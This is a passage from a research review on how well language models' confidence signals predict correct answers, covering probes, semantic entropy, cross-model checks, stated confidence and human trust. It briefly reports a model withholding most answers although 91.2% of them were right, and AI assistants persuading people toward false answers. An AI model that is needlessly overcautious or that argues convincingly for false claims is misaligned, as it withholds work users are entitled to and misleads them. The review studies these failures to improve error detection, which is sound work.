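| Weak ($\Delta = 0.5$) | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Strong ($\Delta = 2$) | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |
| Strong, but a misleading cue subtracts 3 | 84% | 0.53 | 1.29 |

The models' behavior mostly matched the first two rows. At a fixed difficulty, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right, and confidence in wrong answers usually fell as the task got easier. In the contrast task, Qwen2.5 7B's gap had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for image difficulty.

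The same pattern appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 had to recall which of two cities has more people. Qwen was right on 61.8% of these 50,000 comparisons, but its confidence predicted which answers were right even when the ratio of the two populations was held fixed. The gap also helped predict correctness on questions about blurred scenes with several objects, but confidence in wrong answers no longer fell as the images got clearer.

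Kumaran and colleagues also let a model withhold answers in the contrast task, telling it to answer only if it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and accuracy on the rest was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% across all answers. The model chose well which answers to keep, since it mostly withheld those with the smallest gaps. But it was far too cautious, because 91.2% of the withheld answers were right.

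These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues because the two sets of results concern different errors. In the contrast task, mistakes come mainly from noise around the right answer, so they tend to have low confidence. A misleading association instead pushes the evidence consistently towards the wrong answer. The last row of the table shows the same model with such a push added, and its wrong answers have higher confidence than its right ones. Kumaran and colleagues make a related point with a thought experiment in which a model has to judge how often it met an item during a test, but might also count how familiar the item was beforehand. Its confidence could then follow its own evidence perfectly and still be misleading about whether its answer is correct.

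### What hidden states add

Some studies predict correctness from hidden states without separating kinds of error, and their results are also consistent with classifiers missing associated hallucinations. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activity of six post-trained models at the first token of the answer. They report an accuracy of about 75% on trivia and exam questions. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, accuracy was 75.9%, but labeling every answer correct would have scored 69.9%, and the AUROC was 0.647.

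The classifiers did better when the researchers first converted each layer's hidden state into token probabilities and used measures of these probabilities, such as how spread out they were. AUROC on trivia then ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 across the six models. The most useful measures came from the final layer, whose probabilities are the model's ordinary output, but classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those that used only the final layer. So the earlier layers contained some information that the final probabilities had lost or obscured.

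A probe might succeed just by recognising hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this by comparing probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject area. On Kazei's own set of 784 questions, a probe of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers, a difference that could be due to chance. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage on two public sets of trivia questions was 21 to 25 points, and much of what it had learned carried over from one set of questions to another.

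Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states improved error prediction when added to information available without looking inside the model. That information included the text of the question and answer, token probabilities and sampling agreement. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B's error detector by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The increase was only 0.004 when the task was to spot invented catalogue codes, but there the other information had left almost no room for improvement.

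The findings conflict here. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. Question features alone can't easily explain Kazei's result for Llama, but a probe that detected recall could produce it, because most errors about obscure subjects involve little recall. In Cheang and colleagues' data, however, the last-token probe reached 0.69 on associated hallucinations, while token probability was at chance. Their evidence therefore supports a weak signal of correctness for these errors.

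Post-training may account for some of the disagreement. Kazei points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 chat models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Model size is a less likely explanation, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave nearly the same result as the smaller one. Cheang and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3, which had not received the refusal training. Running their test on the same model before and after that training would show whether it makes associated hallucinations easier to detect.

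## Wrong answers that a model gives every time

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal guessing, because guesses tend to vary. But a model that strongly favours one wrong answer will repeat it. That would explain why Cheang and colleagues found agreement between repeated answers much less useful for detecting errors that draw on what the model has learned about a person.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, brought it to a wider audience. Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) illustrated the method with a chatbot that answers six times when asked where the Eiffel Tower is.

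The first step is to draw the answers with some randomness, so that they can differ. In the example, they are "It's Paris", "Paris", "France's capital Paris", "Rome", "It's Rome" and "Berlin". A second model then groups the answers by meaning, usually putting two answers together if each implies the other. That gives three answers for Paris, two for Rome and one for Berlin. The last step is to compute how widely the answers scatter over the groups:

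$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them.

| Six answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Six different cities | 1.79 |
| Paris three times, Rome twice, Berlin once | 1.01 |
| Paris five times, Rome once | 0.45 |
| Paris six times | 0 |
| Rome six times | 0 |

A model that wrongly answers "Rome" six times gets the same semantic entropy score as one that correctly answers "Paris" six times, because the calculation doesn't use the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, so it isn't meant to detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

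### When every sample has the same error

Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how the model spreads its probability across answers. In the surname example, about nine in ten samples would name the city tied to the surname, both for people born there and for those born elsewhere. A model that learns to state its sampling agreement as its confidence would therefore be about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

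In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's main answer. They tested how well several signals separate right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that vary between samples. The tests covered four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science.

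| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The definition nearly guarantees the result for semantic entropy, because when all samples agree, the entropy is about zero and no right answer can score lower. The other rows are more informative. Probes also lost accuracy, but they still separated many self-consistent errors from right answers.

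The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which squares the token probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the 0.9 becomes 0.988, and the chance that 15 samples all give that answer rises from 21% to 83%. A low temperature can therefore hide uncertainty that would show at temperature 1.

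Tan and colleagues also compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking whether sampled answers agree may therefore detect a smaller share of a model's errors as models improve.

On hard questions, high agreement among a model's answers can be weak evidence that the most common answer is correct. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On the science test GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, though its answers agreed less. When they did reach high agreement,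 the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time.

This seems to conflict with Müller and colleagues' finding that sampling agreement was well calibrated. Their models wrote long answers, which may partly explain the difference. When Ding's participants asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% without reasoning. GPQA also offers only four options, and some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

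### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model might repeat a wrong answer because it has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to rule out this explanation by studying questions that a model can answer correctly. They showed the model three solved examples and then asked each question six times, five of them with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six replies matched the reference answer exactly.

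Then they put a short introduction before the same question. In one version, someone who sounds like a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test, and Bob, the weaker one, only needs to pass. If the model answered wrongly after either introduction, they counted the error as one not caused by a lack of knowledge.

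The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more ordinary prompts, including requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 4% and 14% of known questions wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

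To check that the model had the knowledge, the researchers steered its hidden states towards those typical of right answers. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors that the model made despite having the knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that it had got wrong all six times. The difference supports their classification, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

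### How certain the errors were

Both papers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. *HACK* reports that between 9% and 43% of errors made despite knowledge had high certainty. These figures for Mistral 7B show how much the choice of measure can matter:

| Model and questions | Token probability | Gap between top two | Semantic entropy |
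|---|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Base, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 42.1% | 20.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | 22.4% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions | 28.7% | 27.2% | 31.2% |

The percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. The three base models got roughly 4% to 11% of known questions wrong with ordinary prompts, so confident errors would make up at most about 5% of their answers to those questions.

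"High certainty" also depends on where the threshold is set. The researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from errors in a sample with equal numbers of each. With the natural mix, in which errors are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain. But the chosen threshold could still be low. For the base Mistral model with the child prompt, it was a token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version provides stronger evidence of high-certainty errors, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

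Some of the "errors" may also be right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives six examples of confident errors. When asked for the measure of how many species an area has, one model answered "species richness", but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, who played the part in the 1960s series, but Parker played it in the 2018 remake. Right answers tend to have high confidence, so those mislabelled as wrong would be more common among confident errors than among other errors. *HACK* reports a check of 40 answers marked wrong, which found only one that was essentially right, but those 40 weren't selected for high confidence.

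Confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. The base Mistral model's confident errors on Natural Questions under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average when confidence was measured by token probability, compared with 14% for random sets of its errors. But in the earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues found that the least confident errors also recurred. On TriviaQA, the overlap for the base Mistral model was 28% for the most confident errors and 23% for the least confident. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 36% and 14%, respectively.

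In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also measured what share of the confident errors various methods caught. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer caught the smallest share, followed by methods based on sampling and entropy. Sampling and entropy did poorly partly because the researchers had selected these errors for high certainty. Probes did better. The best probe, whose training data contained extra confident errors, beat existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

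Rewording the question might catch some of these errors with less effort. Of the questions that produced an error despite knowledge with at least one of two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% produced one with both. Sampling from a single prompt would miss that difference.

### Asking other models

When a model repeats a mistake, another model might not make it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Hamidieh told MIT News (*A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*) that choosing models from different developers had worked better than more complex ways of picking them.

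The method scores how similar two answers are in meaning. Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among one model's own answers, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the whole group. The total uncertainty adds the disagreement within the model to the extra disagreement between models:

$$(1 - s_{\text{self}}) + (s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}) = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

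Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, one of five models always answers Rome and the other four always answer Paris. The first model's own answers show no uncertainty, but it is the only one of the five that gives that answer, so $s_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.2 and the total uncertainty is 0.8. If all five models always answered Rome, the total uncertainty would be zero. If one model always answered Paris and the other four always answered Rome, the correct answer would have a total uncertainty of 0.8. The score therefore shows how unusual an answer is in the group, whether or not it is correct.

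Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of samples. Across ten tasks, the group method had a higher average AUROC on every one, with gains of up to 0.15. But the practical benefit was often small. These are the accuracies on four of the tasks after withholding the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty:

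| Task | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The method worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right. Disagreement often accompanied right answers where the models could answer different questions from one another, or where many answers were acceptable. On SimpleQA, the method raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

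Some of the benefit of using a second model may come from that model being better, not just different. When Hamidieh and colleagues paired Mistral 7B with one other model, the gain on TriviaQA was greater if the other model was larger, though a model less than half Mistral's size also helped. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. Combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In one test with a much larger second model, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's hidden states.

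### How often models share a wrong answer

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher figure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

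These findings are compatible because the 9.6% includes questions that the second model gets right, while the 60% excludes them. Multiple-choice questions also make models more likely to make the same mistakes, because they offer only a few tempting options. A greater concern is that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for models having the same developer. Two strong models from different developers may therefore provide a less independent check than one might expect.

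Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing a model from another family may not help much. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations with one kind of probe, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The measured rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the rate was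 slightly higher across families than within them.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. If two models each accept both that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, they share an error. But the check misses pairs of models that reject the true claim and accept only the false one.

When several models vote on an answer, choosing models that write differently can slightly reduce the number of wrong majority answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models structure their replies to open-ended prompts, then formed groups of five to vote on answers to ten benchmarks. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

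Unanimous errors can be rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models were unanimous and wrong on only 2% to 3% of 198 science questions. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole, while the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions, among more than 12,000, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. So when nearly all models choose the same answer and it differs from the key, the question may be faulty.

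Outside evidence may expose a real error that all of a model's answers share. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a test on medical questions where all eight candidate answers agreed. After the researchers added retrieved documents that argued against the answer, the majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of the wrong cases and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents changed it in only 1% of the wrong cases, so the content of the evidence mattered. Still, most of the wrong answers stayed the same even with relevant evidence.

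## Confidence that models state, and how readers take it

Asking a model how sure it is takes only one more line in the prompt, while sampling many answers or consulting several models multiplies the computation needed for each question.

A model can give its confidence along with the answer, or rate the finished answer in reply to a second prompt. The scale may run from 0 to 10, from 0% to 100%, or through phrases from "very low" to "very high", to which the researchers assign numbers.

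When a model rates its confidence in an answer, it generates the rating like any other text. The rating can therefore reflect how people usually write about confidence and what post-training rewarded, as well as information about whether the answer is right.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. Across individual answers, the correlation averaged only 0.135, partly because the scores hardly varied. Small base models often gave a confidence of 8 or 10 out of 10, and large post-trained models often had token probabilities near 1. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show which score is the better guide to correctness.

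Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text before the question raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probability. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

Even so, stated confidence can be useful for ranking answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every answer counted equally and 78.3% when answers with higher stated confidence counted for more. But the prompt used for the equal vote didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt may explain some of the gain.

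### A near-perfect ranking on trivia

The strongest result in favour of stated confidence comes from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, in which Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They dropped one question because its answer was disputed. On the other 99, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than agreement with three more sampled answers did:

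| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in reply to a second prompt | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The confidence stated with the answer was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet. Agreement did worse partly because the models repeated some of their mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's appeared again in all three extra answers.

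But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the test can't show how often either model is confidently wrong. DeepSeek's 90 right and 9 wrong answers make 810 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each error appears in 90 of them. Moving a single error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower DeepSeek's AUROC by 0.11.

Accurate labels matter a great deal when there are so few errors. Meyer and colleagues marked the answers automatically, then hand-checked those marked wrong, which cut DeepSeek's error count from 14 to 9. One reference answer was wrong because it listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, when the model's answer of eight was right. The researchers didn't check the answers marked right, so some of those may be wrong.

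Trivia also makes it easier to get a high score of this kind, because a model can rank its answers well just by giving lower confidence on obscure subjects. In a test of longer text, DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people. Its average confidence was 0.92 for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. The AUROC was 0.884, but five errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

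How a model was asked for its confidence affected the score it gave, even when its answers stayed the same. Meyer and colleagues reworded the second prompt, or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. Scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so software using that threshold would treat those answers differently because of the wording alone.

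### Whose answer it appears to be

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. For *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's, then asked how likely it was to be right. They tested six open post-trained models on multiple-choice exam questions, presenting each of the four options in turn, and repeated the test with GPT-5.2. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

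| Measure of confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "True" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The first row shows a token probability, so the bias isn't limited to confidence that models write out. The size of the bias varied widely. With stated phrases, the increase was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 points for Qwen3 30B.

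In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models stated higher confidence in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's. Chat models are known for agreeing with users, which would produce the opposite result. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. But they inserted all four options themselves, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The request for a percentage also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which could have had some effect. The bias also appeared in tests without listed options. On school maths problems, the stated percentage was 10 points higher on average for answers in the model's turn.

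The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking how confident the model is. In the main test, this lowered the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on the measure. But that test favours any method that lowers confidence, because only one in four of the presented answers was right. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and still 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. Lowering every score by a similar amount would improve calibration here without improving the ranking, and would worsen calibration on questions where the model is already underconfident.

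### Hard questions and easy ones

Models are often underconfident on easy questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and followed an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the gap depended on the questions. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On science questions, o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

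Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. The model gets a person's sex and current age, and guesses the age at death. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official US life tables give the actual probability. With a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

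This pattern appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that always stated 60% would be about 50 points too high with the one-year margin and 32 points too low with the 20-year margin. The stated confidence of Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the study, barely changed with difficulty. For every 10-point fall in the best achievable score, its overconfidence rose by about 10 points. The rise was about 6 points for GPT-4o, 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and less than 1 for DeepSeek-R1.

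The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for models sold as reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in the answers from the two Claude Sonnet models. The Sonnet models still adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than Haiku did, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

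*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect of difficulty in 12 models. Average confidence minus accuracy ranged from −3 to 41 points on standard tasks and from 20 to 63 points on hard ones, and every model's gap was larger on the hard tasks. A user therefore can't correct a model's stated confidence by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Stated confidence and token probability on medical exams

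Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of confidence on the same answers in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, giving a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100. Both scores came from the same reply, which avoids the differences in prompts that Kim and Kang found can decide such comparisons. Token probability ranked the answers better for all nine models, including these five:

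| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Stated confidence did badly because it hardly varied. The median was between 90 and 100 for every model. Token probabilities were also mostly high, but small differences among them helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the best threshold for token probability rounded to 100%. Above it, 98% of answers were right, compared with 66% below it. With the best threshold for stated confidence, 95% of answers above it were right, compared with 79% below it. Bentegeac and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same questions they used to test them, so the differences might be smaller on new questions.

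Token probability also ranked answers better on exams from China, Taiwan, France and India, though not always well. On questions from mainland China, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Michael and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probability. But their models reasoned before answering, which can push the probability of the final letter close to 1 even when that letter is wrong. The models in the medical study had to give the letter immediately, so its probability could still reflect doubt between the options. The studies also emphasise different measures. Even in the medical study, the larger models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their token probability, although it ranked answers less well.

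The medical results are old for this field. Bentegeac and colleagues ran the main tests in May and June 2024, and they left out Claude and Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. Stated confidence ranked answers better in the more accurate models, so newer models may well do better. The trivia results for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 fit that trend, but trivia questions and medical exams differ too much to show how much of the improvement comes from the models. Testing current models on the same medical questions would help answer that.

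### What readers infer from wording and length

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how likely they are to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for exam questions, and from a small version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

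When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of whether the answers were correct had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Confidence measured from the models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. So the explanations didn't convey all the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

Participants also generally overestimated how often the models were right. The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. The models answered only 50% to 63% of these questions correctly.

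A second experiment varied the certainty and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty. Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

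*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a smaller effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. Their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low.

Because people respond to wording, a developer could make a model's wording match its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" with low model confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. The researchers didn't run a new experiment in which every participant saw matched wording. When the study came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, UC Irvine (2025) noted that chatbots didn't automatically include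 such wording.

In the exam experiments, matched wording improved participants' judgments of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader knows the subject or can look up the answer.

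### When the advice is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what happens when people get wrong answers from an AI model. Across the experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would lower accuracy.

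Only the second study, with 812 participants, measured confidence. Some participants could ask for the model's answer to each question, and some earned $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

| Condition | Right answers | Declined to answer | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 10% | 1% | 75.9 |
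| No AI, payment | 33% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 17% | 2% | 73.5 |

Without AI or payment, average confidence was close to the share of right answers. With AI available, it exceeded that share by more than 65 points. Participants rated their confidence even when they declined to answer, which could have lowered the average in the group without AI, but only enough to explain a little of the difference. Even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, the average for the answers given in that group would have been only about 36.

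Participants with access to AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. Payment made people ask for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and improved their accuracy. In a later study that showed the AI answer automatically, "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 35% to 1% of unpaid participants' responses.

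Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary how confident the answers sounded, so their experiments show only the effect of receiving an answer. The experiments also don't estimate how often AI advice misleads people in practice. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the same film questions right, apart from the hardest one. People who are used to mostly correct advice have some reason to trust it, and these participants had no sign that this advice was unusually bad.

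People's confidence can also rise sharply when the advice isn't always wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations in which AI assistants argued for true or false answers. On the final questions, participants' average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%. The assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for true answers than when they argued for false ones.

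## Cases where confident answers are wrong more often

Some studies report that language models are more confident when they are wrong. If that were generally true, users should check a model's most confident answers first. But researchers use similar words for four different findings, and each rests on a different comparison:

| Finding | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Most of a model's errors are confident ones | The number of errors at each level of confidence |
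| A model's confident answers are wrong more often than its other answers | The error rate at each level of confidence |
| Weaker models are more confident than stronger ones | The average confidence and accuracy of different models |
| The most probable text is worse than a less probable one | The quality of different outputs for the same input |

A model's confidence is inverted, with an AUROC below 0.5, when its confident answers are wrong more often than its less confident ones. The other findings can all be true of models that usually give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

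### Counting confident errors

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which models from six developers answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the version that buried the evidence, the models gave ratings for 167 wrong answers. They rated 120 of these at 80 or more and only 15 below 50.

These counts don't show that high confidence made an error more likely, and neither did those for the calibrated model that gave 900 confident answers and 100 doubtful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers 90 or more, so almost all its errors had to be in that range. OpenAI's ratings averaged about 98, although only about 82% of the answers were right. That is serious overconfidence, but it doesn't mean that answers with higher ratings were wrong more often.

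### How a useful ranking becomes inverted

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9, because they fit a familiar pattern, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.5. On ordinary questions the model is calibrated, so 10 of the confident answers and 50 of the others are wrong. Now suppose a researcher picks questions that break the pattern more often. The model still follows the pattern and gets every exception wrong:

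| Exceptions among the 100 confident answers | Errors among the other 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 50 | 0.40 |

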